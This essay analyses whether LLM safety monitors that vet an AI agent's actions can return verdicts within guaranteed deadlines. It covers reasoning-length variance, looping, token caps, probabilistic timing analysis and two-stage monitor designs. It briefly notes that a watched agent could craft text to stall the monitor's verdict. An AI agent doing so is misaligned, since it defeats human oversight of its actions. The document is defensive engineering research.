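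An annual competition shows what size of network researchers are working on. The largest network in the 2026 round was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The benchmark designed for transformers had two image models with only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers. Its designers had shrunk them deliberately because transformers are so hard to verify. The task was to prove that a tiny change to the pixels of a given image doesn't change the classification. (Some image generators in the competition also contain transformer layers and have up to 68 million parameters, but only five input numbers vary.)

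The tools may improve quickly. Vibecheck, which placed second, took two months to build with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. But a monitor with 8 billion parameters is about 100,000 times as large as the models in the transformer benchmark.

Verification of language models is also at an early stage, as Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) acknowledge in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*. The models they verify have up to six layers and judge whether a review is positive or negative. The proofs cover small changes to the numbers that represent a single word. The models answer in one pass, so the proofs don't have to account for a generation loop.

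A proof that a monitor stops in time would have to cover every permitted text. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the number of texts grows exponentially with their length, and that a verifier that can only query the model may have to try them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ texts of ten tokens. The paper proposes converting the transformer into a simpler machine that is easier to analyse, but the conversion is approximate and covers only one-layer transformers.

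The proof would also have to cover the token-by-token generation loop. If the verifier can't rule out either of two tokens at each of 20 steps, it has about a million continuations to check, and each can produce a different number of reasoning tokens.

### Models that never stop

A better verifier would not help with some models, because they run until they reach the token limit. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection*, Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) gave a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters 200 problems from an American school mathematics contest. The model finished reasoning on 56.5% of them, after about 4,100 tokens on average, and was still reasoning at the limit of 10,000 tokens on the other 43.5%. Problem difficulty explained less than a fifth of this difference.

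*Know When to Stop* (2026) reports a similar split for another small model, Nemotron-4B. On hard problems, its answers took either fewer than 2,000 tokens or between 10,000 and 25,000. The short answers were right 88% of the time and the long ones 0.6% of the time.

One cause is that models get stuck repeating themselves. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested models at different temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly each token is chosen, and at zero the model always takes the highest-scoring token. All the reasoning models they tested looped at low temperatures. They counted an answer as looping if it contained the same long phrase at least 20 times.

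They explain this partly by the way models learn. Suppose that at some point in a proof, 70% of the training texts continue with the right next step and 30% restate an earlier fact. If the model can't distinguish the right step from four similar ones, it splits the 70% evenly among all five, giving each 14%. Restating the fact, at 30%, is then the most likely output. At temperature zero, the model restates the fact every time it returns to this point, and each repetition makes the next more likely.

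Larger models loop less. At low temperature, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of one model family looped in 76% of its answers, and the 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. Training matters too, since another model with 32 billion parameters looped in only 4% of its answers. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the small reasoning versions of the newer Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models kept reasoning indefinitely on some prompts, while larger ones stopped much more reliably.

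Most of this evidence comes from small models working on mathematics, and a large model that checks shell commands may loop far less often. But a WCET bound has to hold for every permitted prompt, so a single prompt that sends the model into a loop rules out any bound below the cap.

Switching reasoning off doesn't remove the problem completely. On one benchmark in *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), the non-reasoning version of Grok 4.20 generated 870,000 output tokens, compared with 48,000 for the reasoning version. The paper describes this as a suspected malfunction, such as a missed stop token or endless repetition.

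### How much reasoning length varies

Even when models stop, the number of tokens varies widely. *PaperScorer* (2026) tested whether models can predict which research papers get accepted. Like a monitor, the model reads a long text and gives a short judgement. GPT-5.5 used a median of 1,336 to 2,044 reasoning tokens per paper, depending on the set of papers and the input format. Its 95th percentile was 3,580 to 4,482, so one paper in twenty needed at least that many. At 0.01 seconds per token, the median is 13 to 20 seconds and the 95th percentile is 36 to 45 seconds. Gemini 3.1 Pro had higher medians and a similar 95th percentile.

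For short decisions, models often reason much less. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, lists the average number of reasoning tokens per tool call at three effort settings:

| Model | Low | Medium | High | Calls with no reasoning at high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 5.1 | 17.6 | 46.5 | 76.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49.6 | 114.4 | 249.8 | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.7 | 57.8 | 94.0 | 10.2% |
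| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 83.4 | 165.6 | 233.0 | 0.0% |

These averages can be misleading because they include calls with no reasoning. At high effort, Claude Opus 5 averaged 46.5 reasoning tokens per call, but it skipped reasoning in about three quarters of its calls and averaged almost 200 tokens in the rest.

The task can matter even more than the effort setting. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort spent 30,000 to 61,000 tokens reasoning on a single call in a guessing game about Wikipedia articles. It reached its limit of 64,000 tokens before finishing its answer. Raising the limit didn't help, because the reasoning grew to use the extra tokens.

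Reasoning length also varies widely between models. In *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026), the average at each model's longest-reasoning setting ranged from 1,076 tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 to 7,611 for GPT-5.2. An operator who replaces a monitor's model therefore has to measure reasoning lengths again.

The longest responses often can't be measured in full because a token cap cuts them off. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) analysed 88,256 responses with a cap of 16,384 tokens. Two of its models had medians of just over 5,000 tokens, but 12% to 14% of their responses reached the cap. For all four models in the comparison, the 90th percentile equalled the cap.

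### Why the same prompt can give different lengths

An operator often can't bound the number of reasoning tokens by running each important prompt once and recording the length of the output, because the model can give a different answer next time.

One reason is sampling. At temperatures above zero, the program picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and a different early token can lead to longer reasoning. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Length Prediction*, ran the same prompts repeatedly on two models without special reasoning training. For six example prompts, the longest answer was between 2 and 4 times as long as the median. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that an agent's most expensive run on a coding problem generally used about twice as many tokens as its cheapest run on the same problem. *TokenCast* (2026) also reports a wide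 spread across repeated runs of GPT-5.4 agents.

Sampling has no natural maximum length. If a model had a 1% chance of stopping at every step, about one answer in 23,000 would be longer than 1,000 tokens, and a few would be longer still. Real models don't have a constant chance of stopping, but their answer lengths can follow a similar pattern. *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) fitted the token counts for single problems with a gamma distribution, a curve that falls towards zero but never reaches it. The fit was close for three models, but the token counts for a fourth had two peaks.

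Setting the temperature to zero removes this randomness, but rounding can still change the answer. Computers store fractions with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 0.004 to 1.00, it rounds the result back to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 changes nothing. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

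On a GPU, the order of additions depends on the size of the batch. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a prompt can therefore produce different text when the server processes it alone and when it processes it with other requests. The numerical differences are tiny, but they matter when two tokens have almost the same score. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows two answers to one question that were identical until one continued with "know" and the other with "have". In the second run, "have" was ahead by only 0.01 percentage points.

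Yuan and colleagues ran the same prompts at temperature zero on 12 set-ups that differed in batch size and in the type and number of GPUs. With a common 16-bit number format, the length of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's answers to contest problems had an average standard deviation of about 9,190 tokens across the set-ups, compared with 211 for a model of similar size without reasoning training. 32-bit precision eliminated the variation on these problems for both models. On another set of mathematics problems, it reduced the reasoning model's standard deviation from 2,774 tokens to 139.

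Engineers can also write GPU code that always adds numbers in the same order. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes systems that produce exactly the same output in every run, whatever else is in the batch. A given prompt then always produces the same number of reasoning tokens, which helps with testing but doesn't bound the number for an untested prompt. Setting the temperature to zero as well may make the model loop more often.

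New prompts are probably a larger problem than sampling. *TailSieve* (2026) studied a small Qwen model during training and found that differences between prompts accounted for more of the variation in length than sampling did. A monitor constantly gets new prompts, and the agent it watches writes part of them. The agent could try to delay a verdict by finding text that makes the monitor reason for a long time.

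### The largest cap that fits a deadline

Since only the cap limits the number of tokens, a designer with a fixed deadline has to work backwards from it. For a deadline D, the largest cap is

N = 1 + (D − waiting − prefill) / step time

rounded down to a whole number. With the illustrative times from above and a deadline of 2 seconds, this gives 1 + 1.65 / 0.01 = 166 tokens. Other deadlines give:

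| Deadline (seconds) | Largest cap (tokens) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 66 |
| 2 | 166 |
| 5 | 466 |
| 10 | 966 |
| 30 | 2,966 |

With reasoning off, AdaGuard outputs 116 tokens on average, which would fit within a cap of 166. With reasoning always on, it averages 1,069 tokens, so even a 10-second deadline would cut off many of its answers before the verdict.

The cap is only as reliable as the times in the formula. If waiting can take 1 second instead of 0.2, the cap for a 2-second deadline falls to 86 tokens. If waiting stays at 0.2 seconds but a decode step can take 0.02 seconds, the cap falls to 83. The decode step time also has to hold for the longest permitted prompt and answer.

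The designer also needs to check that the program enforces the cap exactly. In the data set of 88,256 responses, 87 had recorded lengths above the 16,384-token cap, by up to 66 tokens. In the illustrative monitor, 66 extra tokens would take 0.66 seconds, about a third of the 2-second deadline.

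## Measured and predicted times as a substitute for a proven bound

With a cap of 4,096 tokens, the illustrative monitor has a bound of 41.3 seconds, but a typical verdict takes 1.54 seconds. An engineer who can't work with such a loose bound may accept a shorter deadline that the monitor misses with some small, known probability. Test runs can support a miss rate of 1% or 0.1%, which is often enough for a firm or soft deadline. If the monitor reasons, test runs can't support a rate of one in a billion unless the deadline allows for an answer that runs to the cap.

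### How many test runs a claim needs

The simplest test is to run the monitor n times and count how often it misses the deadline. Suppose it never does. If the true miss rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest miss rate that still fits the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If 300 runs all meet a fixed deadline, engineers can be 95% confident that at most 1% of later runs in the same scenario will miss it. The same holds if they set the deadline to the time of the slowest of the 300 runs, as *Agentic Driving Coach* did. If one of n runs misses a fixed deadline, the maximum miss rate they can claim with the same confidence rises to about 4.7/n.

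Showing that the miss rate is no higher than 10⁻⁹, the order of magnitude that the strictest safety rules require, takes about 3 billion runs without a miss. At 1.54 seconds per verdict, one machine would take 146 years to complete them.

The runs also have to be independent. At temperature zero, 300 runs of the same prompt produce nearly the same answer each time, so they show how hardware timing varies but little about how answer length varies.

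The car industry's benchmark for AI hardware uses a much less demanding standard. In *MLPerf Automotive*, Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues (2025) chose the 99.9th percentile, the time within which 999 of 1,000 runs finish. A stricter percentile would need more runs, so a test would take weeks instead of about a day. They relaxed the standard to the 90th percentile for the benchmark's only LLM, Llama-3.1 8B. That model handles infotainment, such as help with navigation, which they don't consider safety-critical.

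A percentile doesn't limit how long the slower runs take. A camera system that processes 15 images per second and just meets its time target at the 99.9th percentile still misses that target about once every 67 seconds. At the 90th percentile, one answer in ten can be late by any amount. A driver can tolerate such delays from a navigation assistant, but a monitor that has to stop dangerous commands needs a stricter standard.

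The benchmark's image networks have fairly short latency tails because they do the same amount of work on every image. For the object detector SSD, the 99.9th percentile was 103 to 107 ms on one set of images, compared with a mean of 76 to 78 ms. Llama's 90th percentile was 58 ms, which is far too short to include a chain of reasoning, so the result can't be used to estimate how long a reasoning monitor takes.

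### Extrapolating from the slowest runs

Measurement-based probabilistic timing analysis is meant to estimate miss rates too low to measure by counting misses. The result is a probabilistic WCET (pWCET), a time paired with an upper limit on the probability that a run exceeds it. *A Survey of Probabilistic Timing Analysis Techniques for Real-Time Systems* (Davis and Cucu-Grosjean, 2019) gives 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹⁵ as the typical range for the probabilities of interest.

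The limit has to hold for every permitted way of using the program. Davis and Cucu-Grosjean give the example of a program with two paths, each of which varies randomly in execution time:

| Time budget | Path 1 exceeds it | Path 2 exceeds it | pWCET limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| 30 | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| 40 | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The limit is the higher of the two percentages in each row. With a budget of 40, at most 1% of runs are late in the long run, whichever path the inputs lead to. The WCET is 50, so the 1% limit doesn't mean that the WCET is below 40 with 99% confidence.

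To estimate probabilities for times that never occurred in testing, engineers use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under certain conditions, these values follow one of a small family of curves, whatever the rest of the data looks like. One common method has five steps:

1. Run the program many times and record the execution times.
2. Check that the data meet the conditions of the theory.
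3. Choose a threshold u and keep only the times above it.
4. Fit a curve to the amounts by which these times exceed u.
5. Check the fit, then read off the time that matches the target probability.

(Another method divides the runs into blocks and fits a curve to the longest time in each block.) The fitted curve has the form

P(time > u + y) = s × (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here, s is the share of runs above the threshold, σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. If ξ is negative, the curve ends at a maximum time. If ξ is zero, the probability falls exponentially. If ξ is positive, the probability falls more slowly, and the distribution has a heavy tail.

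The shape makes an enormous difference. Suppose 5% of runs take longer than 10 seconds and σ is 2 seconds:

| Shape ξ | Time exceeded with probability 10⁻⁶ (seconds) | Time exceeded with probability 10⁻⁹ (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 23 | 27 |
| 0 | 32 | 45 |
| 0.2 | 87 | 347 |

With 1,000 runs, only 50 exceed the threshold, so the standard error of the estimated shape ξ is about 0.14. The engineers could easily estimate ξ as 0 when its true value is 0.2, and would then calculate 45 seconds instead of 347.

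The result also depends on the threshold, and Toba, Yano and Azumi (2025) point out in *Generalized Inequality-based Approach for Probabilistic WCET Estimation* that there is no definitive rule for choosing it. They instead use inequalities that need no threshold. Under the simplest one, the probability that a run takes at least b seconds is at most the average time divided by b. If the average is 5 seconds, at most 10% of runs can take 50 seconds or more.

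More refined versions give tighter limits, but heavy tails are a problem here too. For one function in Autoware, an open-source system for self-driving cars, an earlier version gave a limit of about twice the longest observed time at an exceedance probability of 10⁻³. Toba and colleagues reduce this excess by giving extreme values less weight. The inequalities are mathematically certain, but engineers estimate the averages in them from test runs, so those averages leave out any rare, very long run that didn't occur in testing.

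Extrapolation works best when the amount of work hardly varies. *Physics-Bounded mmWave Sensing for Schedulable, Privacy-Preserving Human Pose Estimation* (2026) applies it to a radar system that detects people's poses, using 10,000 frames for each of several settings. All the fitted shape parameters were negative, between −0.12 and −0.08. The estimated times with a 10⁻⁶ probability of being exceeded were only 0.4 to 1.3 ms above a simpler estimate, the 99.9th percentile plus 5%. The paper still describes meeting deadlines as an empirical property of the tested data, not a proven one.

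### Whether an LLM monitor meets the conditions

The theory requires test runs that represent later use, come from the same distribution, and are independent or at least stationary, meaning their statistical pattern doesn't change over time. Statistical tests can check the last two conditions, but they can't show that the test inputs resemble future ones. Davis and Cucu-Grosjean call this a key open problem even for conventional programs.

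**Representative inputs.** A monitor's prompts change whenever its operator adds a policy or the agent it watches takes on a new kind of task. Suppose 1% of the test prompts need long reasoning, and the monitor misses its deadline on a tenth of those and on no others. The miss rate is 0.1%. If the agent's new work raises the share of such prompts to 20%, the miss rate rises to 2%, although the monitor is unchanged. Statistics from ordinary inputs also don't cover inputs that someone has chosen to lengthen the reasoning.

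For a conventional program, engineers can analyse each path separately and use the highest of the resulting curves, so it doesn't matter how often each path occurs. An LLM runs the same code for every prompt, so engineers can't get a similar list of cases from the code. *Run-time pWCET Estimation and Quality Monitoring* (Reghenzani, Sciamanna and Fornaciari, 2021) proposes watching for unexpected behaviour after deployment. An operator could do this by logging the number of tokens per verdict, but would notice a change only after some verdicts had taken too long.

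The condition that execution times all come from the same distribution is hard to meet on a shared server, where the load keeps changing. An operator with a dedicated machine and a fixed model is much more likely to meet it. Even then, different kinds of prompts can produce separate clusters of short and long answers, and a curve fitted mostly to one cluster can be badly wrong about the other.

Consecutive verdicts on one agent share much of their prompt, so a slow verdict may well follow another slow one. If 1% of verdicts are slow and each verdict's time is independent of the last, two in a row are slow 0.01% of the time. If half of all slow verdicts are followed by another, the figure is 0.5%, or 50 times as high.

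This matters when a request has to wait for several others. *What Really is pWCET?* (Bozhko, Marković and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that cycles through four paths, which take 10, 20, 30 and 40 time units, give or take 2. Four runs in a row always take at least 92 units. Yet an analysis that uses a correct pWCET for each run and treats the runs as independent gives about a 25% chance that the four together finish within 90 units.

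Dependence can appear even when engineers repeat a single input under controlled conditions. In *Conditional Work Bounds and Timing Evidence for an Industrial NDT Scan Matcher*, Takano (2026) studied the part of Autoware that works out a car's position by aligning laser scans with a map. Like an LLM, it runs a loop whose number of iterations depends on the input. The loop stops when the position barely changes or after 30 updates. The program should finish within 100 ms, but on artificial stress inputs the fastest case had a median time of 7.7 ms and the longest observed time was 988 ms.

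Takano fitted extreme-value curves to three sets of 1,000 runs for each of several inputs. The correlation between nearby runs reached 0.74, compared with about 0.03 for independent runs. One of the 18 fits also failed a check against its own data. Takano refused to give an execution time that would be exceeded with a probability of 10⁻⁹ because the assumptions behind the fits had failed, even though the fits looked plausible.

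### What a token cap does to the tail

Without a cap, the length of an LLM's answers tends to have a heavy tail. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) reports that, across 1,000 prompts with 100 answers each, the probability of a long answer fell roughly as a power of its length. For example, if doubling the length makes an answer four times as rare, and 1% of answers exceed 1,000 tokens, one in a billion exceeds about 3.2 million tokens. That is longer than most models' context windows, so at such low probabilities the context window or a cap would set the limit.

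A cap cuts every longer response to exactly the maximum length. Two models in the data set of 88,256 responses reached their cap at least 12% of the time. If engineers divided such responses into random blocks of 50, the longest response in about 99.8% of the blocks would be at the cap, so the block maxima would vary too little to fit a curve. *Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013) describes the same problem for binomial variables, such as the number of heads in ten coin tosses. These variables have a highest possible value, and the maximum of a large sample almost always equals it.

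A cap that the monitor rarely reaches is more dangerous, because engineers may not notice its effect. Suppose the illustrative monitor reaches its cap of 4,096 tokens once in 100,000 verdicts. A test of 10,000 runs then has a 90% chance of containing no such verdict, and a curve fitted to the times of the other verdicts might end at 30 seconds. An answer that runs to the cap takes 41.3 seconds, so the correct pWCET is at least that long for any probability below one in 100,000.

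Extreme value theory can therefore give a time shorter than the cap only if the monitor reaches the cap less often than the target probability allows. Engineers would again need about 3 billion runs to show this by counting for a target of 10⁻⁹.

Engineers can instead measure the time for the longest permitted answer directly. Takano similarly limited the amount of work in the program before measuring its time. The limit was 31 passes over 2,000 points with at most 64 neighbours each, or 3,968,000 calculations, and Takano constructed an input that needs exactly that many. For an LLM monitor, engineers can use a prompt of the maximum length and set the program to ignore the stop token until the output reaches its length cap. Statistics then have to cover only variation in the hardware and the queue, which is much easier, though a higher cap gives a longer time.

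### Predicting the length of each answer

A single time limit for all prompts has to allow for the longest answers. A system that predicts the length of each answer could use a shorter limit for most of them. TimeBill, by Fan and colleagues, does this for Qwen2.5-7B, a model without special reasoning training.

Its length predictor is a smaller model with 0.5 billion parameters, which Fan and colleagues trained on the lengths of answers that the main model had actually given. It assigns each prompt to one of 512 ranges, each 16 tokens wide, and uses the top of the range as its prediction. It runs alongside prefill, on a shortened copy of the prompt, so that it adds little or no delay. The team compared it with versions that use fewer ranges or predict an exact number, and with two earlier predictors:

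| Predictor | Mean error (tokens) | R² |
|---|---|---|
| TimeBill, 512 ranges | 42.7 | 0.72 |
| TimeBill, 128 ranges | 49.0 | 0.65 |
| TimeBill, exact number | 64.2 | 0.52 |
| ProxyModel, 5 ranges | 105.7 | 0.15 |
| S3, 10 ranges | 109.0 | 0.00 |

R² is the share of the variation in answer length that the predictor explains. Answers to the same prompt vary in length, so Wang and colleagues train predictors on several answers to each prompt, using either the median length or the whole distribution of lengths.

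TimeBill then converts token counts into seconds, using pk + q for a decode step with k cached tokens and aL² + bL + c for the prefill of L tokens. Fan and colleagues determined the five constants from measurements on one type of GPU. The estimates were off by an average of 1.2% for prefill and 1.7% for decode steps.

To allow for answers that are longer than predicted, TimeBill multiplies the predicted length by a safety factor of 5, up to the token cap. If the estimated time exceeds the budget, it discards a share α of the prompt's KV cache. This leaves (1 − α)L of the prompt's L tokens in the cache, so each decode step takes less time.

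The system uses the smallest α that fits the budget, up to a maximum of 95%. Suppose a prompt of 20,000 tokens takes 3 seconds to process, q is 25 ms and p is 0.001 ms. If the predicted response length is 40 tokens, TimeBill allows for 200. With the full cache, the estimated total is about 12 seconds. To meet a budget of 10 seconds, TimeBill discards about half of the cache. It can't meet a budget of 8 seconds, because the estimate is still 8.2 seconds after discarding 95%.

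Fan and colleagues tested budgets from 5 to 10 seconds on tasks with long prompts. In one test, the system stopped late answers and counted them as empty. In another, it let them finish but skipped the next few requests. TimeBill had the best average score in both and finished about as many answers as a system that always discards 95% of the cache.

With a 5-second budget, raising TimeBill's safety factor from 1 to 5 improved both the score and the share of finished answers. At factors above 5, the score fell because TimeBill discarded too much. In a monitor, what it discards could include evidence of a violation.

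Fan and colleagues call the estimated time a WCET, but in general it isn't a bound. If the predicted output length is 100 tokens, TimeBill estimates the time for 500. The model can still write 2,000 if the output cap allows it. The output is certain to stay within the length used for the estimate only when the cap is lower than five times the prediction.

The test that Fan and colleagues use to support their upper bound provides no evidence that the safety factor of 5 is large enough. They set the cap to 64 tokens, but the lowest possible prediction is 16, and multiplying that by 5 gives 80. The cap therefore determined the planned length for every prompt. Even when the length is certain, the time is still an estimate, because the formulas are fitted to measurements.

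### What conformal prediction could add

A safety factor of 5 does not correspond to any particular miss rate. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, sets the margin from past errors so that predictions are too low no more often than a chosen rate. *MAPS* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses it to decide how much memory an LLM server should set aside for each request.

A small model predicts the length of the answer. For each of the last n answers, the server records by how many tokens it exceeded its prediction, counting zero if it was shorter. The server sorts these errors from smallest to largest. For a permitted miss rate α, it takes the error at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, and adds it to the new prediction. With 500 answers and a miss rate of 10%, it adds the 451st error.

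In the tests, the original predictions were too low for 64% of requests. Adding 10% to every prediction reduced this to 56%, while the conformal margin reduced it to 9%. The largest remaining shortfall was 377 tokens, which would take almost 4 seconds at 0.01 seconds per token.

An operator could apply the same method to response times instead of lengths, which would also cover waiting and prefill. Before the monitor starts, the system would have an estimate that is too low for at most, say, 5% of requests. If the estimate exceeds the deadline, the system could use a faster monitor instead. This would be an improvement for firm deadlines, where an occasional miss is acceptable.

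The method can't reach very low miss rates, because a miss rate of α requires at least 1/α − 1 past answers, which is 99 for 1% and about a billion for 10⁻⁹. The 3/n rule requires three times as many runs because it adds 95% confidence for the particular set of tests that was run, whereas the conformal guarantee is an average over all the sets that could have occurred.

The guarantee also assumes that past and future requests are exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no statistical difference. A change in the agent's work breaks this assumption. Zhang and colleagues use only recent answers so that the margin can adapt. The miss rate stayed close to the target in their tests, but it is no longer guaranteed to do so. They also describe predicting the length of a chain of reasoning as an open problem. Conformal prediction can correct for a poor predictor only by making the margin so large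 that it approaches the cap.

The miss rate is an average over all requests. Suppose 5% of a monitor's prompts are unusual. A margin with an overall miss rate of 10% could be too small for all of them and still be large enough for about 95% of the ordinary prompts. The operator may most need a timely verdict on the unusual prompts. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) addresses the same weakness in a different task by scaling each error by the size of error expected for that input. A monitor's operator could likewise give hard prompts a larger margin if the system can recognise them before the reasoning starts.

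## Token budgets and verdicts that are cut short

A length prediction helps an operator plan, but it doesn't stop the monitor from running longer than predicted. To keep the reasoning within a budget, the program that runs the model can count tokens and end the reasoning at the limit, or developers can train the model to write less. Only a limit that the program enforces supports a timing guarantee, because a model that usually stops after 300 tokens can still write 3,000. Training still helps by making the model more likely to have a good answer when the program ends its reasoning.

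### Stopping the model or forcing an answer

The simplest enforced limit is a hard stop, where the program ends generation at the token cap whether or not there is an answer. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave the model Qwen3-8B 1,319 school mathematics problems under different caps:

| Cap (tokens) | Answers that hit the cap | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.9% |
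| 256 | 59.2% | 51.6% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.0% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.2% |

At 0.01 seconds per token, lowering the cap from 512 to 256 tokens shortens the response by up to 2.6 seconds but lowers accuracy by 40 percentage points. When Verma switched on the model's separate reasoning mode with a cap of 256 tokens, every response reached the cap before the reasoning was finished.

Budget forcing, used in *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), avoids the missing answer by having the program insert the marker that normally ends the reasoning, optionally followed by "Final Answer:". The model then gives its best answer so far. All five test runs with this method stayed within the limit on reasoning tokens, compared with two out of five when the limit was only stated in the prompt. The model couldn't count tokens reliably, even after training for it. When given a limit on the number of reasoning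 steps instead, it wrote fewer but longer steps.

A model that is forced to answer when it reaches its token limit can still answer well. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B on graduate-level science questions with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, which 96% of its answers hit. Forcing an answer raised accuracy by 56 percentage points, which is more than guessing would explain, since the questions have four options and a guess is right only a quarter of the time. On contest mathematics, where a guess is almost always wrong, the gain was 9 points. A monitor also chooses from a short list of verdicts, but a blind guess between allow and block is right half the time, so an operator has to check that forced verdicts are right more often than that.

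To guarantee a worst-case time, the program also has to limit what the model writes after the marker, because the model may go on reasoning or start a long explanation. It can restrict the model to the tokens for allow and block. The monitor then always returns a verdict one token after the reasoning ends, though the verdict may be wrong.

The best limit on reasoning tokens depends on the model. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, forced seven small models to start answering after between 0 and 28,000 tokens of reasoning. One model solved almost 20 percentage points more tasks with a moderate limit than with no limit. Another did best on average with no reasoning.

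### Training the model to keep to a length

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to follow an instruction such as "Think for 512 tokens". They used reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with a high reward more likely. The reward was

(1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |requested length − actual length|

A correct answer that is 500 tokens too long scores 0.85, while a wrong answer of exactly the right length scores 0. Training therefore favours breaking the limit over giving a wrong answer, which is the opposite of what a hard deadline requires. A variant called L1-Max treats the requested length as a maximum, but its reward also falls gradually, so a correct answer slightly over the limit still scores higher than a wrong one.

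On mathematics, the average length of L1's answers was within about 3% of the requested length, but answers that were too long and too short cancel out in that average. The root-mean-square error, in which they don't cancel out, was 18%, and further training reduced it to 10%. On tasks unlike the training problems, even the average was off by 21% to 41%.

With budgets of 512 or 1,024 tokens, L1 still solved 20 to 25 percentage points more problems than budget forcing did, because L1 fit its reasoning to the budget, while budget forcing often stopped the model in the middle of a step.

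Later systems use similar training. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), the South Korean company Naver adopted L1's rewards for a commercial model, with limits from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. *CtrlCoT* (2026) trains a model on examples labelled with their approximate length. *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) steers each step of the reasoning with a chosen strategy, and the model again learns to keep to the budget. None of these limits guarantees a maximum output length unless the program also enforces a cap.

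Models can also learn to keep their answers short without being told of a limit. Developers often cap the length of answers during training to save money, and an answer that hits the cap earns no reward. Zavidnyi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with a cap of about 4,000 tokens and then let it write up to 64,000. Its answers on contest mathematics averaged 4,970 tokens, compared with 27,320 before training. That average is still above the training cap, so the model had learned to write shorter answers but not to stay under the cap.

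Within the 4,000-token budget, this training raised accuracy by 35 percentage points, while forcing the untrained model to answer raised it by 9. But with the 64,000-token budget, the trained model was 30 points less accurate than the untrained one, and making the trained model reason for longer didn't help. An operator who trains a monitor for a tight deadline may therefore gain little from relaxing the deadline later.

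*Reasoning as Compression* (2026) criticises hard limits and simple length penalties for treating all tokens alike. A penalty strong enough to remove repetition from easy cases can also remove necessary steps from hard ones. The criticism is fair, but a monitor with a deadline still has to stop when its time runs out, even if its next step would have been useful.

Asking an untrained model to be brief is the least reliable method. Twist and colleagues asked their models to use no more than 8,000 reasoning tokens. The share of answers over the limit fell from 36% to 22% for the model that responded best, but the request made things worse for one model.

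### A quick verdict first and a better one later

In 1988 Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the term "anytime algorithm" for a procedure that can stop at any moment and return its best result so far. For example, a standard method for the square root of 2 gives 1.5 after one step, 1.4167 after two and 1.4142 after three. Related procedures called contract algorithms must be given their time limit in advance.

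A model with budget forcing resembles an anytime algorithm, since the program can force an answer at any point. L1 is closer to a contract algorithm, because the length has to be in the prompt before the reasoning starts. The comparison is imperfect because a good anytime algorithm gets better with time, whereas SafeGuard, one of the monitors Kazemi Rad and colleagues tested, got worse when it reasoned for longer.

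Jane Liu and colleagues developed imprecise computation for real-time systems at about the same time. It divides a task into a mandatory part, which produces a usable result, and an optional part, which improves that result. Only the mandatory part needs a WCET bound, because the scheduler reserves enough time for every mandatory part and gives the optional parts whatever is left. If the deadline arrives before the optional part finishes, the system drops the unfinished work and uses the mandatory result.

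This suits an LLM monitor well. Its mandatory part can be a one-token verdict, the easiest kind to bound. Reasoning becomes the optional part, so its unpredictable length no longer matters for the guarantee. A monitor built this way could work as follows:

1. The program runs the prompt through the model, lets it choose between allow and block, and stores the verdict.
2. The program goes back to the KV cache for the prompt and starts the reasoning from there. The quick verdict isn't in the context, so the model is less likely to just defend it.
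3. When the model finishes reasoning or reaches the limit, the program inserts the end marker and the model chooses again.
4. If the second verdict arrives before the deadline, it replaces the first. Otherwise the first one stands.

With the illustrative times used earlier, the quick verdict is ready within 0.35 seconds. A 2-second deadline allows 166 tokens, two for the verdicts and 164 for reasoning. If the decode steps are slower than expected, the second verdict may be late, but the monitor already has the first.

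The program should normally hold the action until the second verdict or the deadline, because blocking the action later can't restore a deleted file. If one kind of quick verdict, either "allow" or "block", is very reliable, the program can act on that kind at once. Anthropic's two-stage monitor does this when its first stage allows an action.

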